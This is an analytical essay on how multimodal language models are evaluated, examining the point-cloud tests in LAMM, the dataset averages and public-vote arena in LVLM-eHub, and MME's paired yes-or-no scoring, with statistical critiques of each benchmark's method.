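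Yin and colleagues tested only their own model on the point-cloud tasks, so the results don't show how it compares with others. Few models at the time could read point clouds. Training such a model takes many scans paired with text, and *Qwen-3D* (2026) still describes the scarcity of such data as an acute limitation. LAMM's training data had about 10,000 point-cloud examples and 186,000 image examples.

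ScanQA originally asks for free-text answers, but Yin and colleagues turned it into a six-option multiple-choice test, using GPT to write the wrong options. Without training on the task, the LAMM model scored 26.54%, about 10 points better than guessing. After fine-tuning, it scored 99.89%. With the same kind of fine-tuning, it scored 11.89 mAP in 3D detection and 3.38 in grounding, so it apparently answered almost every question about the rooms correctly even though it could locate very few objects in them.

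Yin and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. But overfitting in the ordinary sense, where a model memorises its training questions, lowers scores on new questions. A nearly perfect test score suggests that the training and test questions have something in common. The answer options are a likely cause. People wrote the correct answers and GPT wrote the wrong ones, so a model could learn to recognise the human answer by its style without using the point cloud. Overlap between the training and test questions would also raise the score. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on only the questions and options would help to test whether writing style explains the result.

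Later researchers ran this kind of test on other models, using the free-text version of ScanQA. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, fine-tuned each model twice, once with the 3D input and once "blind", with only the text. They also used SQA3D, where each question comes with a description of where the observer is standing. A lenient form of exact matching gave these scores:

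| Model and dataset | With 3D input | Blind | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEO, ScanQA | 32.3 | 33.0 | −0.7 |
| LEO, SQA3D | 52.2 | 50.6 | +1.6 |
| Chat-Scene, SQA3D | 57.2 | 51.4 | +5.8 |

The 3D input barely helped LEO. Many questions have answers that are easy to guess without it. Ma and colleagues give the example "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?", where the answer is nearly always a television.

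They then removed every SQA3D question that any of three models had answered correctly both with and without the 3D input, along with those that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. LEO's score fell from 52.2 to 19.1, partly because LEO was one of the models used for filtering, so many questions it had answered correctly were removed. GPT4Scene is a fairer test because it played no part in the filtering. Its score fell from 63.3 to 36.9, which suggests that easy questions had inflated the scores.

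Ma and colleagues also tried giving more weight in training to answers that were hard for the blind model to guess. LEO improved from 19.1 to 29.3 on the filtered questions but dropped from 52.2 to 48.2 on the full SQA3D. A developer who looked only at the full SQA3D would have concluded that the new training was worse.

Their other test turns the observer by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and changes the correct answer to match. If the whiteboard is on your right and you turn around, it should be on your left. The resulting Viewpoint Rotation Score averages the shares of cases in which a model gets at least one, two, three and all four versions right:

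$$\text{VRS} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} P_k$$

This measure is the same as ordinary accuracy, although Ma and colleagues call it stricter. A case with three correct answers counts towards $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, and so contributes three quarters of a point, as it would if each question were marked separately. The individual shares are more informative. GPT4Scene, the best of the five models, got at least one version right in 55.5% of cases, at least two in 14.3%, at least three in 2.5% and all four in 0.5%. If it had answered each version independently, with an 18.2% chance of being right, the figures would have been about 55%, 15%, 2% and 0.1%. So knowing that the model was right from one direction would help very little in predicting whether it would be right from another.

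Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Point, the Vision and the Text*, found a similar weakness by asking about pairs of objects in both directions. A model that answers that the lamp is left of the bed should also answer that the bed is right of the lamp. Each pair yields four questions, and the point-cloud models answered all four correctly for fewer than 10% of the pairs. They scored higher than language models that worked from written descriptions of the rooms, but about 8 points lower than image models fine-tuned for the task.

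Ordinary pictures can therefore replace much of what a point cloud provides. Jin, He and Yang (2025), in *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o a single rendered image of each object in 3D MM-Vet, a test for point-cloud models. It scored 58.1, compared with 43.2 for the best 3D model. GPT-4o did less well on whole rooms. On SQA3D it got 44.8% from one view from above, while the best 3D model got 52.6%. That comparison favoured the 3D models, which had trained on the benchmark or on similar tasks, while GPT-4o had only a few examples in its prompt. *Spatial-MLLM* (2025) describes a model trained for spatial questions that uses only video. The model beat several models with 3D input on ScanQA and SQA3D, including Chat-Scene, but Video-3D LLM, which also uses depth information, did better.

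Even the coordinates in a question can reveal the answer. Some 3D tests mark an object with a box and ask what it is, and a long, low box in a living room is probably a sofa. In *P$^3$-VLM* (2026), a language model that received no scan identified 36.4% of the objects in the Nr3D dataset from their boxes, and 18.0% when a single point replaced each box. LAMM's detection and grounding tasks don't have this leak because the box is the answer, not part of the question.

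## Existing datasets and a public vote: LVLM-eHub

For LVLM-eHub, Xu and colleagues tested eight models on 47 existing datasets, more than three times as many as LAMM uses. They also compared the models through a website where visitors could put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. InstructBLIP came first in five of the six groups of abilities that the datasets cover, but only sixth of eight in a published ranking based on the votes. The team concluded that InstructBLIP had overfitted to existing tests. That explanation is plausible, but the scores and the votes are both too rough to establish it.

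Besides BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, the team tested LLaMA-Adapter V2, Otter and VPGTrans. LLaMA-Adapter V2 and Otter were trained on LLaVA's instruction examples. VPGTrans connects BLIP-2's image encoder to Vicuna and was trained on the same 3,500 instruction examples as MiniGPT-4. All eight models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results below date from June 2023, although Xu and colleagues published a journal version in March 2025.

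### Six abilities and four methods

| Ability | Datasets | What the models do | Method | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual perception | 8 | Classify pictures, count objects, say whether an object is present | Question answering | Accuracy |
| Visual knowledge acquisition | 17 | Read text, find details in receipts and forms, write captions | Question answering | Word accuracy, F1 or CIDEr |
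| Visual reasoning | 13 | Answer questions, judge whether a picture supports a statement | Question answering for 12, multi-turn reasoning for 1 | Mostly accuracy |
| Visual commonsense | 2 | Answer questions about typical colours, shapes and materials, and about film scenes | Likelihood scoring for 1, multi-turn reasoning for 1 | Accuracy |
| Object hallucination | 3 | Say whether an object is in the image | Question answering | Accuracy |
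| Embodied intelligence | 4 | Write plans for a robot or game character | User study, plus examples | Ratings from 1 to 5 |

The total of 47 counts three versions of one hallucination test separately. It also counts WHOOPS, a collection of strange synthetic images, once for captions and once for questions.

In question answering, a script marks the model's written reply, so the reply's form can matter as much as its content. VSR, for example, asks whether a statement about the position of objects is true or false. Guessing would get about 50%, but Otter scored 6.40%, so most of its replies probably contained neither word.

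Likelihood scoring avoids that problem. For ImageNetVC, the team put each candidate answer into a sentence of the form "[Question] The answer is [Answer]." and compared the probabilities, averaging the results over five similar prompts. BLIP-2, mPLUG-Owl and Otter differ by at most 0.03 points on each of the five kinds of question, which Xu and colleagues don't discuss. On colour, for instance, they scored 26.22, 26.20 and 26.21. BLIP-2 has a different image encoder, language model and training data from the other two, so the three scores are unlikely to be this close on every kind of question if the models were using the images. Perhaps each model kept choosing the same answer whatever the picture showed, or the test had a fault.

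In the user study, 15 raters judged plans for six household scenes without knowing which model had written each one. They scored the plans on object recognition, spatial understanding, conciseness, reasonableness and whether they could be carried out. For the other three environments, including Minecraft and a simulated kitchen, the team showed examples instead of collecting ratings. In one example, the models had to plan how a robot should move a kettle to the top left burner, unless it was already there. LLaVA correctly identified that the kettle was already there, while BLIP-2 just repeated the task, writing "Move the kettle to the top left burner step."

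The evaluation method varies by task, so a model's score for an ability also depends on how it was measured. In visual commonsense, mPLUG-Owl and Otter scored about 0.045 higher than BLIP-2, out of a maximum of 1. The three models tied on ImageNetVC, so the whole gap comes from VCR, the only commonsense dataset where ChatGPT helped produce the answers.

### An average that depends on the best model

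The datasets use different metrics, so Xu and colleagues divided each model's score on a dataset by the best score that any of the eight achieved on it. The average for an ability is the mean of these ratios:

$$A_m = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{s_{m,d}}{\max_k s_{k,d}}$$

Here $s_{m,d}$ is the score of model $m$ in row $d$ of the results table, and $D$ is the number of rows. The formula prevents CIDEr from dominating the average, as it does on GVTBench, but it also gives full weight to datasets on which every model failed.

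SROIE, which asks for details such as the company name on a scanned receipt, is the clearest case. InstructBLIP had the best F1 score, 0.09 out of 100, while a specialised system scored 97.81. BLIP-2 scored 0.08, which becomes a ratio of 0.89, so a difference of 0.01 points lowers its ratio by 0.11. On IIIT5K, a text-reading dataset where the best model scored 83.90, a model would have to score 9.3 points below the best for its ratio to drop by the same amount.

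InstructBLIP's average for visual knowledge acquisition is 0.967 out of a maximum of 1. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from FUNSD, a set of scanned forms that is one of 17 datasets in the group, even though none of the eight models could do the task. InstructBLIP scored 1.03 on it and LLaMA-Adapter V2 scored 2.16, while a specialised system could reach 89.45.

Adding a model can also change the other models' scores, and even their order. In visual reasoning, MiniGPT-4 scores 0.527 and Otter 0.513. Suppose a ninth model scored 95% on VSR, where the previous best was 63.63%, but did not beat the best score on any other dataset. MiniGPT-4 would drop to 0.510 and Otter to 0.511, putting Otter ahead even though neither model's answers had changed.

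### InstructBLIP's lead

The table gives the averages for all six abilities. BLIP-2's last figure is recalculated from its ratings.

| Model | Perception | Knowledge | Reasoning | Commonsense | Hallucination | Household plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | 0.928 | 0.967 | 0.908 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.772 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.858 | 0.927 | 0.759 | 0.535 | 0.945 | 0.674 |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 0.813 | 0.443 | 0.833 | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.922 |
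| LLaVA | 0.615 | 0.377 | 0.771 | 0.791 | 0.595 | 0.879 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.831 | 0.286 | 0.420 | 0.579 | 0.673 | 0.785 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.727 | 0.346 | 0.527 | 0.565 | 0.594 | 0.805 |
| VPGTrans | 0.563 | 0.720 | 0.588 | 0.522 | 0.565 | 0.789 |
| Otter | 0.661 | 0.237 | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.633 | 0.761 |

Xu and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's lead to its training on 13 question-answering datasets. They think it did well on tests that resembled this training but generalised poorly to planning household tasks and to visitors' open-ended questions.

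Comparing InstructBLIP with BLIP-2, the model it was built from, gives this view some support. InstructBLIP did far better on OCR-VQA, a set of questions about book covers (60.20 against 38.85), but worse on VSR (41.28 against 63.63) and on science questions (46.26 against 60.73). Such large losses would be surprising if the extra training had simply improved its vision. Training that suited some datasets better than others would explain both the gains and the losses.

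Question-answering data can't account for most of InstructBLIP's success at reading text, because BLIP-2, which had no instruction tuning, was on average only 3 points behind it on the 12 text-reading datasets. VPGTrans came third, well behind both. The team's other explanation is more plausible, that all three models have a large image encoder and a Q-Former trained on many image-text pairs. But it is incomplete, since MiniGPT-4 also uses BLIP-2's encoder and read text poorly.

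The team did not report whether InstructBLIP's lead was smaller on datasets unrelated to its training than on related ones, a comparison needed to show overfitting. InstructBLIP also came first of 18 models on SEED-Bench, for which Li and colleagues generated new questions, so its success was not limited to familiar datasets. It seems safer to conclude that its training helped it on some of these tests than that it generalised poorly.

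### Answering yes to every question

POPE tests object hallucination with questions such as "Is there a person in the image?" Each version uses 500 COCO images and six questions per image, about half of them on objects that are present. The absent objects are random in the first version and common ones in the second. The third version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork beside a plate. These scores are for the version with common objects:

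| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of "yes" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | 84.15 | 85.96 | 81.60 | 83.72 | 47.47 |
| BLIP-2 | 80.10 | 90.49 | 67.27 | 77.17 | 37.17 |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 56.82 | 53.89 | 94.20 | 68.56 | 87.40 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 55.83 | 53.61 | 97.13 | 69.09 | 91.20 |
| LLaVA | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100.00 | 66.67 | 100.00 |
| Otter | 49.56 | 50.07 | 95.92 | 65.79 | 96.58 |
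| MiniGPT-4 | 49.31 | 63.56 | 58.03 | 60.67 | 48.29 |
| VPGTrans | 47.86 | 70.37 | 55.90 | 62.92 | 51.92 |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects for which the model says yes. LLaVA answered yes every time, which gave it perfect recall and 50% precision. F1 combines the two, and is misleading here:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667$$

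LLaVA thus has a higher F1 than three models that sometimes answered no. The team's normalised average, which uses accuracy, has a similar weakness because it doesn't subtract the score a model could get by guessing. Random answers would score about 0.589 for hallucination, more than VPGTrans did.

The figures for MiniGPT-4 and VPGTrans are inconsistent if every reply was a yes or a no. A model that says yes about half the time, and is right in 64% of those cases, should have an accuracy of about 63%, but MiniGPT-4's is 49%. Some of its replies were probably neither, which lowered its accuracy without affecting its precision. If so, part of its apparent hallucination is a failure to answer yes or no.

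From these results, Xu and colleagues concluded that models with a moderate amount of instruction tuning are prone to hallucinate objects. A bias towards answering yes is a simpler description of LLaVA's behaviour. In the user study, raters gave LLaVA the highest object-recognition score of the eight models, 3.88 out of 5. A model that answers yes to every question will wrongly confirm that a picture contains a fork, but it may not mention a fork when it describes the picture without being asked about one.

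### A near-zero score for a correct caption

Xu and colleagues give two examples of captions that fit the photograph but received a CIDEr score of 0.001, the tiara and a cheeseburger. They conclude that the metric doesn't suit MLLMs. CIDEr breaks captions into runs of one to four words, and gives each run $k$ in a caption a weight:

$$w_k = (\text{frequency of } k \text{ in the caption}) \times \log\frac{\text{images in the test set}}{\text{images whose human captions contain } k}$$

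It then measures how similar the model's list of weights is to that of each human caption. Openings such as "The image features a close-up view of" lower the similarity because people rarely begin captions that way, so wordier models score lower for their style.

However, the examples may overstate the problem. "Tiara" is a rare word, so it should carry a large weight, and three of the five human captions contain it. A low score would make sense, but 0.001 is hard to explain. The team may have calculated the score for each photograph separately. In a test set of one image, the logarithm is zero for every word in the human captions, so the score falls to almost zero whatever the model writes.

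The choice of prompt affected the published results more than these two examples did. Changing the prompt more than doubled VPGTrans's CIDEr score on the NoCaps dataset. The results table uses the higher score, which puts the model second of the eight, while the lower score would have put it last.

### ChatGPT as a partner

SNLI-VE asks whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Asking the models directly gave no meaningful answers, so Xu and colleagues used multi-turn reasoning on 500 of the questions:

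1. ChatGPT breaks the main question into smaller ones.
2. The MLLM answers these from the image.
3. ChatGPT reads the answers and decides whether it can settle the main question.
4. If it can't, it asks more questions, up to a fixed number of rounds.

BLIP-2 scored 32.00%, about the same as guessing, while the seven instruction-tuned models scored between 52.20% and 59.00%. On VCR, tested the same way, BLIP-2 scored 31.60% and the others 41.40% to 54.20%. Most of the instruction-tuned models had done worse than BLIP-2 on the ordinary question-answering tasks. Xu and colleagues took the reversal as evidence that instruction tuning works once the evaluation is good enough, and that multi-turn reasoning reduces hallucination.

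But ChatGPT gives the final answer, and it may be able to guess it from the wording of the statement or from what is usually true of such scenes. The seven instruction-tuned models differ widely on other tasks but scored within 7 points of each other on SNLI-VE, which would make sense if ChatGPT were guessing many of the answers. BLIP-2's short replies may have given ChatGPT too little information.

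Running the procedure with answers about the wrong picture would show how much ChatGPT can achieve without help. The team could have tested the claim about hallucination by repeating POPE with multi-turn reasoning. Instead, they supported the claim with a few illustrated examples, so it remains a hypothesis.

### How the arena turns votes into ratings

Two months before LVLM-eHub appeared, LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, started collecting votes on text chatbots. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) paired anonymous models at random and ranked them by Elo rating, a system from chess. Xu and colleagues did the same for models that take images. Visitors could ask anything, but only in a single exchange, because longer conversations needed too much computing power. They then chose from "Model A", "Model B", "Tie" and "Both are bad".

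An Elo rating predicts how often one model will beat another. If the ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of model A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each vote, the rating moves towards the result:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the constant $K$ sets how far one vote can move a rating. With $K = 32$, two models that start at 1,000 move to 1,016 and 984 after one beats the other. If the loser wins the next vote, it ends up about 3 points ahead, even though each model has won once. The order of the votes therefore affects the ratings, which makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for models whose weights stay the same.

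### What 1,425 votes can show

The team had collected 634 votes by 3 June 2023 and 1,425 by 13 June. On both dates, about 22% of the votes chose "Both are bad". Model A and Model B won almost equally often, so visitors did not noticeably favour one position on the screen.

In the published list, mPLUG-Owl leads with 1027.0 and BLIP-2 is last with 949.4. The 77.6 points between them correspond to an expected score of

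$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-77.6/400}} \approx 0.61$$

So the best model would beat the worst about 61% of the time. InstructBLIP is 23.3 points below mPLUG-Owl, so mPLUG-Owl would win about 53% of their contests. That small gap is very weak evidence for a claim of severe overfitting.

The differences are also small compared with the likely error. Each vote involves two of the eight models, so 1,425 votes amount to about 356 per model if the pairing was even. If "Both are bad" counts as half a win for each side, the 95% margin of error of a model's win rate is roughly

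$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.25}{356}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a margin of about 32 points. Leaving those votes out raises it to about 41. Only BLIP-2 is clearly separate from the leaders. To distinguish mPLUG-Owl from MiniGPT-4, which is 5.7 points behind, would take about 14,000 decisive votes between those two alone.

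The order changed between the two dates, as one would expect from such margins. Xu and colleagues name five models that were in the top three on one date or the other, so only one can have been there on both. VPGTrans was one of the five, yet it is seventh in the list with published ratings.

*VPGTrans* (2023), the paper that introduced that model, contains another list from the same arena, with no date:

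| Model | LVLM-eHub list | *VPGTrans* list | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mPLUG-Owl | 1027.0 | 996.3 | −30.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1021.3 | 1011.9 | −9.4 |
| Otter | 1013.2 | 981.5 | −31.7 |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 1010.2 | 1023.0 | +12.8 |
| LLaVA | 1009.7 | 1019.9 | +10.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 1003.7 | 999.5 | −4.2 |
| VPGTrans | 974.3 | 1012.1 | +37.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 949.4 | 955.8 | +6.4 |

The leader of one list is sixth in the other, and VPGTrans moves from seventh to third. BLIP-2 is last in both.

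### Are human votes worth the trouble?

Two rival teams criticise LVLM-eHub's use of human judges. Liu and colleagues object, as they do with OwlEval, that human judgements are costly and hard to reproduce. Li and colleagues also object to the cost, and to the bias that people introduce. Xu and colleagues accept that the method takes effort, since each additional model needs many more votes.

Liu and colleagues also see advantages in human judges, who can recognise paraphrases and weigh several qualities of a reply at once. Another advantage, which they don't mention, is that visitors to the arena ask their own questions. Developers therefore can't train a model on a fixed set of test questions, and the arena can reveal weaknesses that no dataset covers. Letting visitors choose the questions also makes the results harder to reproduce, because two models' ratings may rest on quite different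 questions.

Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, tested whether another group of people would vote the same way. They collected 30,000 votes on conversations about images in LMSYS's arena, and had four doctoral students judge a sample. The students' votes ranked the models much as the public had, with a rank correlation of 0.87. On individual conversations, users and students agreed 72% of the time when ties were left out, and students agreed with each other 77% of the time. So a single vote is noisy, but the noise mostly averages out. The students judged existing conversations, though, so the test doesn't show that a new set of questions would produce the same ranking.

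Chou and colleagues also replaced Elo's running updates with a Bradley-Terry model, which fits the strengths $\beta$ of all models to all votes at once:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The order of the votes then makes no difference. Researchers chose this method for the same reason in *GeoArena* (2025), an arena for geographic reasoning about images, and in *MemeArena* (2025), where models judge other models' analyses of harmful memes.

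### Length, style and careless votes

The Bradley-Terry model can also estimate how much style influences votes. Chou and colleagues added the differences in length and formatting between the two replies to the equation. Length had by far the largest effect. Each unit of normalised length difference corresponded to about 47 Elo points overall (a coefficient of 0.27) and 80 points for captions (0.46). InternVL2 was the highest-rated open model, largely because of its style.

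This offers another explanation for the 2023 arena results. BLIP-2, which came last, also wrote the most concise plans in the user study, followed by InstructBLIP. Visitors may have preferred longer replies, and Xu and colleagues did not adjust for length. If InstructBLIP learned to be brief from question-answering datasets, its training hurt its arena results by shortening its replies, not necessarily by making it worse at understanding unfamiliar images.

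It is hard to tell whether a preference for longer replies is a bias, because longer replies may also contain more useful information. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a much larger study of text chatbots, faces the same difficulty. It covers about 137,000 French votes and found that bold type and a varied vocabulary were the two features most consistently associated with winning. The votes came from an arena run by the French government. The arena team's own paper, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both replies carefully and may prefer a model because it is faster.

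People can also get facts wrong about a picture they can see. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives an example from VL-RewardBench, a set of human preferences. The question is how many tracks are visible in the snow. The image shows several, but the recorded human preference is for the reply that mentions only one.

### Arenas in 2025 and 2026

Small samples remain a problem, although researchers now tend to report the uncertainty. For *VibeVideoBench* (2026), people compared videos that nine AI systems had made by writing code. The best system was 39 Elo points ahead of the next, but the researchers concluded that they could not tell which of the two was better. *SlopBench* (2026) included an arena for repetitive AI writing, and treated its results as exploratory. The arena had 142 to 181 games per model, about as many as LVLM-eHub's arena had on 3 June 2023.

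Even a large arena's ranking can depend on a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests for this by using an approximation to find the votes that most influence the order of two models, removing them, and fitting the ratings again. If removing a tiny share of the votes changes which models are at the top, the ranking is fragile, even if its confidence intervals are narrow.

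Companies can also exploit random error. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. LVLM-eHub's arena was less exposed to this because its team chose eight models that were already public.

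A good rating for text doesn't guarantee one for images. In June 2024, LMSYS (2024) found that Claude 3 Opus was well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on text but about level with it on images. A model can also succeed at a task with visual material without using vision. In *BrowserArena* (2025), users compared AI agents carrying out tasks on real websites. An agent based on R1 got the highest rating, although R1 was the only model tested that could not process images.

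## Yes-or-no questions in pairs: MME

MME avoids most of the marking problems of LAMM and LVLM-eHub by using only yes-or-no questions, which a script can mark without a caption metric, a human judge or a second language model. However, a model can get half of such questions right without using the image. Fu and colleagues therefore wrote two questions for every image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The pairs expose models that answer yes to every question. They are less useful for ranking the better models, because several subtasks are so small that one answer can change the order.

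### Fourteen subtasks

Fu and colleagues had four requirements for a benchmark. It should cover both perception and cognition (combining what is in the image with the language model's knowledge to work out an answer). As far as possible, its questions and answers should not come from public datasets. Its instructions should be short and the same for every model, and the replies should be easy to count.

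| Group | Subtask | Images | Source of the images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Existence, count, position and colour of objects | 30 each | COCO |
| Perception | Film posters | 147 | Public dataset |
| Perception | Celebrities | 170 | Public dataset |
| Perception | Scenes, landmarks, artworks | 200 each | Public datasets |
| Perception | Printed text | 20 | Public dataset |
| Cognition | Commonsense reasoning | 70 | New photographs and generated images |
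| Cognition | Calculation, translation, code | 20 each | New photographs |

In the celebrity questions, a red box marks an actor's face and the model is asked whether a given name is correct. A commonsense question might show a down jacket and ask whether it is suitable for cold weather. For calculation, the model reads an addition or multiplication problem from a photograph. The translation questions cover the English meaning of Chinese text, and the code questions require the model to follow a simple program.

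The MME team argue that a model that saw a COCO photograph in training has not seen their questions about it. The wording is new, but a model that remembers a COCO caption such as "three dogs on a beach" could use it to answer a question about the number of dogs.

### Scoring a pair

The MME team rejected multiple choice in 2023 because they doubted that models could follow the instructions, but their later video benchmark has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, according to Epoch AI's *Video-MME* page.

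MME reports two percentages for each subtask. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and accuracy+ is the share of images for which it answers both of the image's questions correctly. The subtask score is the sum of the two, so the maximum is 200. The subtask scores add up to a maximum of 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition.

Suppose a subtask has $N$ images, and the model gets both questions right for $b$ of them and exactly one right for $s$ of them. Then

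$$\text{accuracy} = 100 \times \frac{2b + s}{2N} \qquad \text{accuracy+} = 100 \times \frac{b}{N}$$

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{4b + s}{2N}$$

An image with two right answers is therefore worth four times as much as an image with one.

The table shows the expected scores for a model that ignores the images. Fu and colleagues give the percentages for random guessing, and the other figures follow from the formula.

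| Strategy | Accuracy | Accuracy+ | Subtask score | Perception | Cognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer yes | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 200 |
| Answer yes at random 90% of the time | 50 | 9 | 59 | 590 | 236 |
| Flip a coin for each question | 50 | 25 | 75 | 750 | 300 |
| Accept one claim in each pair by a fixed rule and reject the other | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |

A model that always says yes gets one of the two answers right for each image, so its accuracy+ is zero. A model that says yes at random with probability $q$ gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is highest, at one quarter, when $q$ is one half.

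The last row shows why a middling score, even one above 75, doesn't prove that a model used the image. Suppose every pair about position asks whether one object is to the left of another and then whether it is to the right. A model that always accepts "left" and rejects "right" will get both answers right when the object is on the left, and both wrong when it is on the right. If the two cases are equally common, the model scores 100 without using the image.

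The score also depends on how a model's errors are spread across images. GIT2 and Otter each got 36 of the 60 position questions right. GIT2 got both questions right for 11 images and Otter for 8, so GIT2 scored 96.67 and Otter 86.67. But GIT2 also got both wrong for 5 images, and Otter for only 2. This scoring is defensible, since a model that gets both questions wrong has at least given different answers to different claims, but it means that the score measures consistency as well as correctness.

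### Yes-bias

On counting, PandaGPT scored 50.00 for accuracy and 0.00 for accuracy+. It got exactly one of the two questions right for each of the 30 images, which random guessing would do about once in a billion attempts. It had the same scores on position, colour, printed text and calculation. Fu and colleagues attribute such scores to models always answering yes, although always answering no would produce them too.

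The pattern also fits Xu and colleagues' results on POPE, the object hallucination test in LVLM-eHub. mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 91% of the POPE questions about common objects, and on MME's counting and position tasks it scored 50.00 for accuracy and 0.00 for accuracy+.

InstructBLIP is a less extreme case. It answered 32 of the 60 position questions correctly, which looks like guessing. But it got both questions right for only 4 of the 30 images, so it must have got one right for 24 and neither for 2. Random guessing would get exactly one right for about 15 images. InstructBLIP probably gave the same answer to both questions about most of the images.

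Ordinary accuracy can hide this bias if a test has more questions with one answer than the other. *Q-Bench+* (2024), a benchmark about image quality, reports that every model tested was more accurate on questions whose answer was yes. These made up 62% of its yes-or-no set, so a model that always said yes would get that score. The researchers corrected for this by averaging the accuracy on the two kinds of question, which would give the same model 50%. MME needs no correction because it has equal numbers of each kind, and a model that always said yes would score zero on accuracy+.

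MME cannot show why a model says yes too often, because every question ends with the same request to answer "yes or no". A yes may reflect agreement with the claim, a bias towards the word "yes", or a bias towards whichever option comes first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these three causes in ten frontier models' answers to written moral dilemmas. The causes may differ for questions about images, but a developer could test for the order bias in MME by changing the request to "no or yes" for half of the questions.

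MME's pairs balance the answers for each image, but not for each question. *NaturalBench* cites the MME question "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?", to which the answer is yes 97.5% of the time. A model that has learned this can answer the question without the picture. NaturalBench avoids this by pairing two questions with two images, chosen so that each question has a different answer for each image. A model that gives the same answer to a question whatever the image shows will then always get one of the two wrong.

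### What one answer is worth

Every subtask has the same maximum score, so a single answer matters far more in a small one. In a subtask of $N$ images, a model loses $150/N$ points for the first wrong answer about an image. That is 5 points in a subtask of 30 images, 7.5 in one of 20, and 0.75 in one of 200. A second wrong answer about the same image lowers the score by only a third as much.

Otter, Lynx, WeMM, Muffin and SPHINX share first place on existence with 195 points. Each answered 59 of the 60 questions correctly. Another five models share second place with 190 points, with one fewer correct answer each.

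The gap is even narrower in the cognition ranking, where Lion is second with 445.71 and WeMM is third with 445.00. A model gains the same 0.71 points by answering one question about a commonsense image correctly and the other question about that image incorrectly. But Lion scored much higher than WeMM on calculation (105 to 57.5), and WeMM scored much higher on code (117.5 to 67.5).

Equal weighting also gives half of the perception score to the five smallest perception subtasks, which contain only 13% of the images. If every image counted equally, InfMLLM would fall from second place to fourth, behind SPHINX and Lion, while WeMM would stay first. But the score would then mostly measure performance on landmarks, scenes, artworks, celebrities and posters, simply because the team had more pictures of those, so neither weighting is obviously right.

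In *SEED-Bench*, Li and colleagues object that benchmarks with fewer than 3,000 questions, including MME, give unstable results. The MME team's successor, *MME-RealWorld* (2024), largely addresses this objection with 29,429 human-written questions in 43 subtasks. Each subtask has at least 100 questions, whereas MME's smallest subtasks have 40.

### The results for 30 models

Fu and colleagues had tested 30 models by late 2023, and the number is unchanged in the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The table shows the five models with the highest perception scores, GPT-4V, and some of the earlier or weaker models. Scores are rounded, and totals for models outside the published top tens are recalculated from the subtask scores.

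| Model | Perception (of 2,000) | Cognition (of 800) | Existence | Count | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeMM | 1,622 | 445 | 195 | 140 | 127 |
| InfMLLM | 1,568 | 347 | 190 | 152 | 143 |
| SPHINX | 1,560 | 310 | 195 | 160 | 153 |
| Lion | 1,546 | 446 | 190 | 155 | 153 |
| LLaVA | 1,531 | 295 | 185 | 155 | 133 |
| GPT-4V | 1,409 | 517 | 190 | 160 | 95 |
| BLIP-2 | 1,294 | 290 | 160 | 135 | 73 |
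| InstructBLIP | 1,213 | 292 | 185 | 143 | 67 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 967 | 276 | 120 | 50 | 50 |
| PandaGPT | 643 | 229 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 582 | 144 | 68 | 55 | 43 |
| Coin-flipping | 750 | 300 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

WeMM's exact perception score was 1,621.66. The model listed as LLaVA is probably LLaVA-1.5, a later version of the one that answered yes to every POPE question in June. GPT-4V came tenth on perception, partly because it refused to identify celebrities and scored zero on that subtask. It led on cognition, mainly because it scored 170 on code, where the next model scored 117.5.

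Of the four subtasks that use COCO photographs, position was the hardest. Fourteen of the 30 models scored below the 75 points expected from coin-flipping, and only seven scored above the 100 that a fixed rule could reach. Muffin shared first place on existence and led on counting, but scored only 66.67 on position. So a model could be good at identifying and counting objects but poor at judging their relative positions. Later models did much better, and Fu and colleagues' subsequent leaderboard lists Qwen-VL-Max with 176.67.

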